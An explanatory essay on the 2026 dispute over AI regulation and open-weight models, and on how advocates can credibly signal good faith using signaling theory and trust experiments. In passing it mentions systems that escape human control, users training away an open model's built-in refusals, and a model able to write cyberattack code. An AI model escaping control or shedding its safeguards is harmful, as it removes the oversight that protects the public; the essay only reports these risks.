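# How AI policy advocates can credibly signal good faith to skeptical opponents

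## The dispute over AI rules and open models, and why each side doubts the other

Since about 2023, lawmakers, companies and researchers have argued over whether the law should bind the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models. Two loose camps have formed. The safety camp wants binding rules because its members expect severe harm without them, such as attacks on computer networks, help with biological weapons, or systems that escape human control. The open-model camp wants developers to remain free to publish their models, and everyone else to remain free to use and modify them.

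Supporters of AI rules and supporters of open models disagree about facts, such as how dangerous the next model will be, but they also doubt each other's honesty. Supporters of open models accuse the other camp of serving companies that don't let people download their models, and are accused in turn of fronting for investors and chip-makers. Better evidence about AI does little to reduce this distrust, because people who suspect a speaker also suspect the speaker's evidence. Campaigners had the same problem in earlier fights over genetically modified crops, encryption and nuclear power.

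### Why nobody can recall a published model

An AI model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and whoever holds them can run the model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, keep their best models closed, which means they hold the weights on servers they control and sell access. This lets them refuse requests, watch for misuse, fix faults and cut off customers. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Users pay only for computing, and no supplier can take the model away. Chinese labs are now the default source of open-weight models worldwide, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026).

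Developers cannot recall or shut down a model once they publish its weights, because every downloaded copy runs without their servers. Users can also train away the built-in refusals. Both camps agree on these points. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July 2026 company post that released weights "cannot be withdrawn". The companies behind that month's main letter in favor of open models conceded that the weights pass "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. Supporters like that no single company decides who may use the model or how, but this worries Amodei.

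A regulator can order changes to a closed model after its release, but can act on an open model only before its release. So when someone in the safety camp proposes mandatory testing, people in the open-model camp tend to interpret it as a ban, whatever the speaker meant.

Financial interests don't fully explain either side's position. The anti-monopoly writer Matt Stoller (2026) pointed out in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that the stock-market listing Anthropic was then preparing would make millionaires and billionaires of many people who warn of AI catastrophe. Yet Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned a few weeks before the expected listing and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Among supporters of open models, Nvidia sells the chips the models run on, but Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher and former White House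 technology adviser, wants Chinese open models to stay available because AI research would suffer without them.

### The letters of July 2026

The dispute escalated over Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs that it accused of stealing American research. The alleged method was distillation, training one model on the outputs of another.

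OpenAI and Anthropic compete hard for customers, but that July they were giving policymakers similar warnings about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* noted that closed labs stand to benefit when officials scrutinize open ones more closely. The two companies' positions differed somewhat. OpenAI, which has published an open model, told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and asked for a national framework for evaluating new models, but did not explain how openness would fit into it.

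Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, answered on July 24 with a public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X. The signers asked Washington to widen access to computing for startups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also asked officials not to treat ordinary distillation as theft. On safety, they argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can inspect, and that dependence on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

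Tom's Hardware observed in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the first signers sold access to a closed frontier model (frontier models are among the most capable of their time). OpenAI and Google, which do, signed over the weekend. By August 3 the list had passed 270 names, according to Tim Scott's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026). It included Amazon, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the research group EleutherAI.

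Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline to sign. In a post three days after the letter, Amodei wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The real disagreement with the letter was narrow and factual. The signers held that broad access helps defenders, while Amodei thought it at least as likely to help attackers, above all in biology, where an attacker might weaponize a virus quickly but a vaccine campaign takes years.

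A second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on July 28. In it, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, as the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded in *Open letters about AI development*. Scott, a left-wing critic of both texts, thought they led to the same outcome, in which AI is used throughout the economy and a few companies own the strongest systems and help write the rules for them.

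### The case against the safety camp

The oldest charge is regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. David Sacks, the investor who served as Donald Trump's AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex" with a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). Rules that look even-handed can reduce competition because tests and paperwork cost roughly the same whoever does them. A company with billions in revenue can pay for them, but a startup or a university group that gives its model away has no sales to cover the cost.

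Not all of the officials who made this charge stuck to it. In 2026 the same administration began discussing formal government review of new models, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved good enough at writing cyberattack code to alarm the security agencies. According to Platformer, the model's abilities prompted the shift, and its account does not mention anything the safety camp did to prove its sincerity.

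Anthropic's denial that it wants a ban has done little to persuade its critics. The headline of Mike Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) goes on to say that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good", and the article notes that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. In *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (2026), the software developer Xe Iaso argued that calling for what amounts to a ban is calling for a ban. Iaso has a point, because requiring tests that no open model could ever pass would be a ban. But Amodei says that testing should settle whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk, and someone who would accept a passing result has not proposed a ban. The disagreement is then about who sets the tests and whether open models could pass them.

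Anthropic's conduct has also fed the suspicion. When it released its Claude Fable 5 model, it sent certain risky requests to an older, weaker model and told users about the switch, except when a request looked like distillation. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* recounts that researchers took this as an effort to hobble open-source work. Anthropic apologized. A contributor to The American Conservative read the episode as proof that the motive behind the safety talk was "control of the technology". The episode doesn't prove that, since a company may both guard its product and fear it. Still, it showed customers the dependence that open-model advocates had warned about, and Anthropic had hidden the switch from them.

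Critics also attack AI safety groups over their funding. The largest single funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was also an early investor in Anthropic. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published by the Foundation for Freedom Online, an advocacy group that campaigns against online censorship, describes a loop in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups interpret the alarming results, philanthropies subsidize journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear gives the evaluators more power. Ties like these show personal connections and financial dependence, but not that a donor ever changed a finding. Still, a safety researcher with one dominant funder would find it hard to prove that no donor had.

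Some opponents also fear what a law may become. In *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), a newsletter written from the safety side, Zvi Mowshowitz described an early reaction to a federal bill that July. The critic granted that the bill did not "kill open source" but condemned it anyway because "the regulator could move the thresholds". Mowshowitz, exasperated, answered that no law can deal with catastrophic risk and also promise never to restrict any open model, whatever happens. That is true, but the critic's worry is about what future officials might do, so an advocate can't resolve it by pointing to the current exemption.

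Critics who want more regulation share some of these doubts. Timothy Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called for rules but warned against leaving them to Anthropic and OpenAI. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the big labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Matthew Petti, writing from the libertarian side, would probably not support the same bill as these critics, but he also doubts the people now asking for one. In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), he argued that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands.

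### The case against the open-model camp

Doubts about the supporters of open models also begin with money. Nvidia, AMD and Intel signed the July letter, and all of them sell chips. Dell sells servers, and Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst invest in startups that would rather not pay a closed lab for every query. Companies benefit when the things customers need to buy alongside their products get cheaper, and if good models are free, more of an AI budget goes to hardware. Mowshowitz read the letter this way, and quoted others who asked when Nvidia would publish its driver software and Microsoft its Windows code. The criticism is fair, but a commercial motive for openness doesn't make the arguments for it wrong, just as Anthropic's revenue doesn't refute Amodei's claims about viruses.

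Hidden sponsorship is more serious because it deceives people about who is speaking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, investigated AcutusWire, which Mowshowitz describes as a fake news site run by bots and funded by Leading the Future, a lobbying group that fights AI regulation in elections. Mowshowitz says the group's money comes mainly from Andreessen Horowitz and from the OpenAI side. If so, the two camps are harder to tell apart, since OpenAI is a closed lab that critics accuse of wanting regulation. Tyler Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, claimed more broadly that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying the accusation that safety advocates are bought. He also granted that well-funded groups were pushing warnings about AI risk, and that any powerful interest deserves skepticism.

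The complaint that best fits the letter itself is that signing it required nothing of the signers. OpenAI and Google signed and still kept their best models closed, and nobody had to publish a model, fund a laboratory or give up a contract. Mowshowitz called it "cheap talk", the economists' term for a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. Plenty of the 270 signers probably meant every word, but their signatures aren't evidence of sincerity or insincerity. OpenAI signed in the same month that it issued warnings about open weights, which shows how little signing committed anyone to.

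### Alexander's rebuttal, and what it leaves standing

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the fullest answer to the capture charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026). He called three versions of the story "clearly false": that the companies warn of doom to advertise how powerful their products are, to distract from present harms, or to win rules that shut out rivals.

He first argues that experts outside the companies worry as much as those inside. A 2024 survey covered 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented at major AI conferences. Over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, now campaign on the danger. The third, Yann LeCun,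 is unworried and runs a $3 billion AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, to stay free to criticize the company.

The second argument is that Amodei's concern about AI predates Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. He took part in a long recorded debate on the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI existed and while he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he spoke publicly of his fear of an arms race between labs and his hope that they would cooperate. This seems to me decisive on the narrow question of whether the warnings are a pose, because he could not have adopted the belief to protect a company that did not yet exist.

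Alexander's third argument is that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". One reason, which Mowshowitz gives, is that proposals to slow or test the leading models burden the leading companies and often no one else. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a bill with independent testing every six months and lawsuits by the state attorney general, while OpenAI endorsed a version without them. Backing the stricter bill would be an odd choice for a company trying to capture its regulator. The argument is much weaker for chip controls and curbs on distillation, which Anthropic also wants, because they mainly burden its competitors.

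The best reply to Alexander's argument came a month before his post, in David Karpf's *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026). Karpf, who writes on technology and politics, grants that the insiders "do believe what they are saying". But he argues that sincere people can be wrong and can persuade one another into extreme conclusions, and that the leaders of competing companies will drop any promise once it becomes inconvenient. Stoller similarly argues that the executives are still asking to set the rules, whatever they believe.

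Karpf overreaches in places. He says the believers don't want government to regulate them, but Amodei explicitly asks for mandatory tests. His comparison of the movement to a cult doesn't address its claims. But nothing Alexander presents refutes Karpf's point about promises. A record going back to 2013 can show that a person isn't lying about a belief, but not that the person's company will obey a rule that would make it lose its lead.

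### What good faith means

Good faith means being honest about one's aims, interests and evidence, and being willing to abide by a fair result. Alexander's evidence is about honesty, while Karpf's doubt is about willingness to abide by the result, so both can be largely correct.

A person can be wrong and still act in good faith, and Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) treats Scott Alexander that way. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network who sympathizes with open-weight labs, counts Alexander among his intellectual heroes. But he thinks Alexander is badly wrong to favor letting safety-minded companies race ahead so that they can pause near the dangerous point and use their lead to make AI safe. Buterin argues against the plan at length without calling Alexander a shill.

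Popularity is no better as a test of good faith. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) attributes the company's isolation partly to an "insistence on being right rather than liked". OpenAI and Google escaped that isolation by signing a letter, but signing it didn't show what they would accept. Persuasiveness is also a poor test. Buterin quotes an old essay by Alexander that calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it is stronger in the hands of people who have the truth. Rhetoric works equally well for anyone, so an advocate who trains only in rhetoric gets better at something a fraud can also do.

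Having an interest in the outcome is not bad faith either. A chip-maker can say openly that free models help it sell chips, a closed lab can say that testing rules would burden its rivals, and both can still argue honestly. It is harder to commit to changing position if the evidence goes the other way. The July signers wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", and Amodei wanted "rigorous pre-release testing" to answer the disputed questions. Each side offered to follow the evidence, but in their letter the signers did not say what demonstrated harm would lead them to accept a limit on open weights, and in his post Amodei did not say what test result would lead Anthropic to leave a powerful open model alone.

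## What makes a signal of good faith believable

In July 2026 both sides offered to follow the evidence, but such offers are easy to make. An opponent can't observe a speaker's intentions and knows that a dishonest speaker would have made the same offer. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since about 1960, in cases involving both job applicants and nuclear powers. Most conclude that an act is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere party would probably not have done it.

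### The separating condition

*Job Market Signaling*, by the economist Michael Spence (1973), describes an employer who can't tell, when hiring, how productive an applicant will be. In his example, one group of applicants is worth 1 to the employer and a more productive group is worth 2. Anyone can get schooling, but each unit costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group half as much, perhaps because they find studying easier. Schooling doesn't make anyone more productive. The employer pays 2 to applicants who have reached some level of schooling, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

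Reaching y* therefore raises an applicant's wage by 1. It costs a less productive applicant y*, so they won't do it if y* is above 1. It costs a more productive applicant y*/2, so they will do it if y* is below 2. So if y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants go to school, and the employer can tell the groups apart.

The same reasoning applies to good faith, with trust in place of the higher wage. An act separates sincere from insincere parties when

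cost to a sincere party < gain from winning trust < cost to an insincere party.

With a threshold of 1.5, schooling costs Spence's two groups of applicants 0.75 and 1.5 for a gain of 1, so only the first group goes to school and the condition holds. With a threshold of 0.8, the costs are 0.4 and 0.8, so everyone goes and the employer learns nothing. With a threshold of 2.5, the costs are 1.25 and 2.5, so nobody goes.

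The size of the burden a signal imposes matters less than people tend to assume. In Spence's model, a schooling threshold of 1.9 separates productive applicants from less productive ones no better than a threshold of 1.1, but it places nearly twice the burden on the productive ones. An advocate should therefore look for the least burdensome act that a fraud would still refuse. Spence also showed that productive applicants can end up worse off than if nobody signaled, since they take on schooling only to distinguish themselves from others. Honest advocates may resent having to prove their honesty for much the same reason.

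### What talk can do without any cost

Words alone can carry information if the speaker and the listener want nearly the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who advises a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. In the model, the sender never reports exactly what he knows, only a range in which the truth lies. The closer the two parties' preferences, the more informative the advice can be.

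A numerical example shows how quickly information is lost as an advocate's and a lawmaker's goals diverge. Suppose the advocate knows how dangerous an AI model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The lawmaker wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, while the advocate wants them stricter by 0.1. The lawmaker can't trust a precise figure, because the advocate would inflate it. The advocate can still credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If the danger is exactly 0.3, the advocate wants a strictness of 0.4. The lawmaker, going by the middle of each range, would set 0.15 after hearing "below" and 0.65 after hearing "above". Both are 0.25 away from what the advocate wants, so the advocate gains nothing by misreporting. If the advocate wants rules stricter by 0.25 or more, the lawmaker can learn nothing from the advocate's word alone.

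The two AI camps want very different rules, so statements from one to the other should carry little information, even when they are sincere. Allies can rely on words more, which is why a text that requires no sacrifice to sign, like the open-weights letter, can reassure supporters and leave opponents unmoved. The model leaves out reputation, which people who speak in public for years can lose by lying. Spence noted that reputation makes signals believable when they come from prominent people who signal repeatedly, as signaling costs do for job seekers. A lobbyist who will need the same lawmaker next year has more reason to be accurate than a stranger who appears once.

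### Working out how much an act should change a mind

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much a given act should change an opponent's belief that an advocate is sincere. An opponent who sees a 30% chance of sincerity would expect 30 of 100 such advocates to be sincere and 70 not to be.

Suppose an opponent believes that 30 out of 100 advocates are sincere. If 90% of sincere advocates and 80% of insincere ones would make a particular statement, then 27 sincere and 56 insincere advocates make it. An opponent who hears it should put the chance that the advocate is sincere at 27 out of 83, or about 33%. If the advocate instead does something that 60% of sincere advocates and only 10% of insincere ones would do, then 18 sincere and 7 insincere advocates do it, and the opponent should raise the estimate to 18 out of 25, or 72%.

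The table also shows what the opponent should conclude if the advocate doesn't make the statement or perform the act, and what a much more suspicious opponent, who starts at 5%, should conclude in each case.

| What the opponent sees | Sincere advocates who would do this | Insincere advocates who would do this | Belief in sincerity, from 30% | Belief in sincerity, from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the cheap statement | 90% | 80% | 33% | 6% |
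| Declines to make it | 10% | 20% | 18% | 3% |
| Performs the costly act | 60% | 10% | 72% | 24% |
| Doesn't perform it | 40% | 90% | 16% | 2% |

Making the easy statement raises the opponent's estimate that the advocate is sincere by 3 percentage points, while declining to make it lowers the estimate by 12. Advocates therefore have good reason to sign a harmless letter, but little reason to expect credit for it. In this example, 40% of sincere advocates don't perform the act that requires a sacrifice, perhaps because they can't, and the opponent wrongly lowers its estimate for them to 16%.

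### Sacrifices that prove nothing

In the example, the sacrifice persuades the opponent because only 10% of insincere advocates would make it. If insincere advocates were as likely to make it as sincere ones, the opponent's estimate should stay at 30%, however large the sacrifice.

If a billionaire covers advocates' losses, the losses no longer deter insincere advocates. If the opponent believes that half of all insincere advocates have such a backer and would perform the act, the same act raises the opponent's estimate that the advocate is sincere to only 34%, about as far as the easy statement did. This depends on how many insincere advocates the opponent thinks have backers, even if that estimate is unfair.

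The insincere party may also have more to gain from being trusted. Suppose lawmakers' trust is worth $50 million to a company that plans to write its own rules, and $1 million to a small charity that wants honest ones. Only the company would spend $5 million to win that trust, so seeing the spending should make an observer more suspicious.

A sacrifice can also be good evidence of the wrong trait. Spence pointed out that a signal can separate people by one ability but not another, because how hard it is to send may depend only on the first. Daniel Kokotajlo's willingness to lose $2 million in OpenAI equity is strong evidence that he believes his warnings, since a person who didn't believe them would have kept the money. It is weaker evidence that he would accept reassuring test results, because a zealot who would reject them all might have given up the money too.

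### Tying one's hands instead of spending money

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up their own freedom to choose. A general who burns the bridge behind his army shows that he won't retreat. Schelling used the same idea to explain promises. Companies benefit from their legal right to be sued, because without it nobody would sign a contract with them.

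In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a national leader to make a commitment credible. A leader can sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops, which takes money whatever happens next. Or a leader can tie hands, for instance by publicly pledging to defend an ally, which requires little now but leads voters to punish the leader for backing down. In Fearon's game model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands.

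Tying hands suits policy advocates because the cost falls almost entirely on the insincere party, as the separating condition requires. Suppose an AI company endorses a rule and commits to paying a large penalty if it later lobbies against that rule. A company that intends to keep its word expects to pay nothing, while one that intends to break it expects to pay the whole penalty. Spending the same sum in advance would cost both companies the same amount. Spending is also a poor signal in this dispute because each camp already suspects the other of having too much money behind it.

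Fearon found that the ability to tie hands makes war more likely at the outset, because leaders who have bound themselves find it hard to back down. Similarly, an advocate who has sworn never to accept a certain exemption may have to keep fighting after the evidence has changed. Promising to follow the result of a test avoids this, because it commits the advocate to a procedure but leaves the outcome open. Tying hands also works only if someone can notice a breach and impose the penalty. Fearon noted that real leaders sometimes bluff, although his model implies they shouldn't. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) showed that bluffing becomes possible when a single act, such as mobilization, both sinks costs and ties hands.

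Small penalties may not make a promise more credible. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of signal to Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands. Installment costs are fixed costs that the signaler will have to pay in the future, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs are costs that the signaler has already paid but can offset later by keeping its word. In controlled experiments on all four, low-cost signals that used sunk costs, installment costs or tied hands were no more credible than free ones, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. Reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low. An advocate with little money might therefore do better to leave a deposit with a neutral party, who returns it once the advocate has kept the promise, than to accept a small fine for breaking it.

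### Reassuring a rival

Fearon's leaders want to look resolute, while an advocate in a policy dispute usually wants to look safe to deal with. Andrew Kydd studied how states can do this in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He imagined two states, each unsure whether the other only wants security or would attack given the chance. A state that only wants security can reassure its rival with a concession big enough that a state planning an attack would not risk it, but small enough that a peaceful state could survive if the rival took advantage.

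Kydd's main example was the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1987 to destroy more missiles than the United States did, withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan, and announced in 1988 that he would cut the armed forces by half a million. Western leaders who had dismissed his speeches took these steps seriously. By the same logic, an AI company would reassure critics by backing a rule that limits its own products rather than a competitor's.

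The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a gradual approach in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule whether or not the rival responds, makes it easy to verify, and invites the rival to do something similar. If the rival does, the next step is larger. Each step is small enough that the first side can still defend itself. In June 1963 John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained, and by August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. The treaty is weaker evidence for Osgood's approach than it looks, because Kennedy announced talks on a treaty in the same speech.

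Osgood's small steps are easy to begin but also easy to fake. Suppose 60% of sincere parties and 40% of insincere ones would take any given step, and an opponent initially puts the chance that the other side is sincere at 30%. After four steps, each decided separately, that estimate should rise to about 68%. But if an insincere party decides once to play along and then takes all four steps, the later steps add no evidence, and the estimate should stop at 39%. A sequence of small steps builds trust only if each one gives an insincere party a new reason to quit, so each step must be larger than the last.

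### Advocates who take their own advice

Experiments on the general public have tested an idea close to the separating condition, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's theory of credibility-enhancing displays. According to the theory, people infer what others believe from acts that anyone who didn't hold the belief would have good reason to avoid. For example, someone who says that a wild mushroom is edible could be lying, but almost certainly isn't if they also eat it.

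*Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (Bollinger, Gillingham and colleagues, 2018) examines a campaign for rooftop solar panels in 58 American towns with a total of 1.4 million residents. Volunteer organizers who had installed panels through the program recruited 62.8% more residents than organizers who had not.

Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues describe the design in a near-final draft under the same title. The campaign ran in Connecticut from 2012 to 2015, with a volunteer "ambassador" in each town. Ambassadors weren't randomly assigned to install panels, so keener ones might have both bought panels and recruited harder. The researchers therefore compared ambassadors by whether their roofs suited solar panels, which should be unrelated to their enthusiasm. The effect remained, at about 27 extra installations per town. In the draft, which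 covered 56 towns, the gain in recruits was 38%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Kraft-Todd and colleagues then ran randomized online experiments. In the first, 200 people read an appeal from an ambassador and rated how likely they were to install panels, on a scale from 1 to 7. They averaged 5.06 if the ambassador had installed panels and 3.97 if not. In the second, 399 people were also told they had accidentally overheard the ambassador's private opinion of solar power. They averaged 4.89 if the ambassador had no panels but praised solar power in private, and 2.46 if the ambassador had panels but privately doubted it. The panels mattered mainly as evidence of what the ambassador really thought. In a third experiment, with 1,206 people, the effect was smaller for four less popular habits, such as buying only used goods. A leaked message that contradicts an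 AI company's or lobbying group's public gesture would probably wipe out the gesture's value.

Shahzeen Attari of Indiana University and two colleagues studied how people judge advocates who don't follow their own advice. In two large online surveys, each participant read one of 18 short stories about a climate researcher who gives a talk on saving energy, then rated the researcher's credibility from −1 to +1, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016). The average rating was +0.55 when the researcher's home used little energy and 0.00 when it used a lot.

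Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, repeated the test with 3,646 people and also asked about policies. Credibility averaged +0.51 for the frugal researcher and +0.07 for the wasteful one, a gap of about 22% of the credibility scale. Support for most of the policies differed by only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, or about 5% of its range, and the difference for renewable energy was too small to distinguish from chance. Hypocrisy therefore reduced the speaker's credibility more than it reduced support for the policies. In a separate study of 1,772 people, researchers who had since cut their energy use regained most of their lost credibility, so an AI company with an embarrassing record could still gain something by changing its conduct.

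Attari came to doubt that this advice was enough. In Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, she recalled an audience member who asked why anyone should listen to her when she had flown to the meeting. She pointed out that there is always more a person could give up. Her participants also cared more about home energy than about flying, although flying makes up more of a researcher's carbon footprint. Audiences evidently judge by what strikes them as hypocritical, which may not be what matters most. Similarly, an open-model company that publishes one model can face demands to publish the next, so it helps to say in advance what it will and won't publish.

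### Humility and admitting uncertainty

Many people advise advocates to admit what they don't know. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies of a similar idea, with 2,034 participants. In one, 317 people read an article about an invented scientist studying long COVID. Some read a colleague's remark that she was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something", others read that she was not afraid to assert what she knew, and a control group read neither. On a seven-point scale of trust, the humble version scored 6.43, the neutral one 6.17 and the assertive one 5.62, though the gap between humble and neutral was too small to rule out chance. In a second experiment, on talking across political divides, people trusted the humble scientist more than the neutral one but were no more likely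 to believe the research.

In all these experiments, the article described the scientist's humility. In the fifth study, 679 people instead read an interview in which the scientist showed humility by changing a belief, admitting limits in the methods, or admitting limits in the results. None of the three raised overall trust above the level for a neutral interview. Admitting limits in the methods also lowered belief in the research from 5.39 to 5.02, and admitting limits in the results lowered it to 4.89. Trust was already above 6 out of 7, so it had little room to rise, but the results also fit the theory, because it is easier to sound modest in an interview than to get a colleague to vouch for one's modesty. Visible arrogance lowered trust more than humility raised it, which fits the general finding that people lose trust faster than they gain it.

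Reviews of the wider research found similar results. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments that compared communicators who mentioned uncertainty with those who didn't. It found no overall effect on trust, and 23 of the 28 studies had null results. The finding held for the seven studies without major design flaws. But most of the studies used fictitious communicators, so they can't rule out an effect for a real person with a history. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by only 0.09 standard deviations, and that reporting disagreement among experts lowered it by 0.12.

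Admitting uncertainty may reduce the trust an advocate loses after being wrong, even if it wins none at first. A review article, *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, describes an experiment by Batteux and colleagues on COVID-19 vaccines. Participants' trust in a government representative fell when they learned that a vaccine worked less well than the representative had said, but it fell less if the representative had admitted uncertainty at the start. Forecasts of what the next AI model will be able to do may well be wrong, so an advocate is safer giving a range than a single confident figure. Advocates should give the range because it is accurate and shouldn't expect opponents to reward them for it.

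### From the public to organized opponents

Participants in these experiments were mostly paid volunteers judging strangers they had no reason to hate. In the 2019 study by Attari and colleagues, about 40% called themselves liberal and 14% conservative. An organized opponent in the AI dispute may have spent years collecting reasons for suspicion. The table above suggests that an act that raises a mildly skeptical person's belief in the advocate's sincerity from 30% to 72% would raise it to only 24% in someone who starts at 5%. Such an opponent would still be fairly sure that the advocate is insincere, even if the advocate made no mistakes.

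Political identity makes trust harder to earn. *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025), a study of 7,800 Americans, confirmed that liberals trust scientists more than conservatives do, and messages tailored to conservatives did not close the gap. Researchers planning a large test of 20 messages wrote in *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* (2026) that there was still little evidence on what raises such trust. The effect of admitting uncertainty also varies with what people already think, according to Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*.

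Organized opponents also have jobs and donors, so a lobbyist may privately conclude that the other side is honest and still have to fight its bill. Survey ratings can't capture this, so an advocate can learn more from what opponents do, such as whether they drop an accusation or agree to a meeting. Undecided legislators and their staff may be a better audience, because they see the same act but haven't staked their careers on its being fake. Attari and colleagues cite evidence that legislators respond far more to organized activists than to public opinion, so a modest change among activists could matter more to a bill than a large change in a public survey.

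Opponents check promises more closely than the public does. A rival group's lawyer will read the penalty clause in a company's promise, which someone answering an online survey won't do. So enforceable commitments probably work better on organized opponents than on ordinary people, and symbolic gestures probably work worse, though no experiment in this literature has tested that directly. The Cold War cases come closest because they involve real adversaries, but the Soviet economy was failing when Gorbachev made his concessions, and skeptics in the West could reasonably suspect that he was yielding because he had to. An AI company that accepts a rule just before a legislature would have imposed it invites the same suspicion.

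## Finding out which doubt to answer

An act that only a sincere advocate would perform won't reassure opponents if it answers a doubt they don't have. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his OpenAI equity doesn't reassure a developer who already believes him but fears how a regulator will use the law in five years. Advocates should therefore start by listing what their opponents suspect. For each suspicion, they can then look for something a guilty party would refuse to do.

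### Matching suspicions to measures

Each camp holds most of these suspicions about the other in some form.

| Suspicion | Example from the AI dispute | Act that would answer it | Why a guilty party would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive: the advocate wants to hurt competitors | A closed lab backs tests that mainly burden open models | Back a rule that costs the advocate's own side at least as much | The rule would no longer give them an advantage |
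| Money: a funder decides the advocate's position | A safety group depends on one donor, or an open-model group depends on investors | Publish all funding and lobbying, and let an outsider check the records | The records would show the influence they deny |
| Hidden aims: the advocate wants more than the stated policy | The safety camp secretly wants a ban, or the open-model camp would fight any rule | Name in advance the test result that would change the advocate's position, and agree to be bound by it | They might have to give up their real aim |
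| Later expansion: the rule will grow | Officials lower a threshold until it covers small developers | Write the threshold into the law and give the law an end date | They would need a public vote to widen or keep the rule |
| Broken promises: the advocate will back out | A lab drops a safety commitment when a rival pulls ahead | Leave a deposit with a neutral party, who keeps it if the promise is broken | They would expect to lose the deposit |
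| Competence: the advocate doesn't understand the technology | Forecasts of dangerous abilities rest on bad tests | Run a joint study with critics and publish the result either way | They would expect the study to expose them |

Insincere advocates can partly fake some of these acts. A front group can truthfully name its only donor if that donor is another front group, so disclosure has to identify the original source of the money. A fixed threshold stops officials from quietly widening a rule, but no legislature can stop a later one from passing a stricter law. An honest advocate may still lack competence and do badly in the joint study, but it is better to learn that before the law passes.

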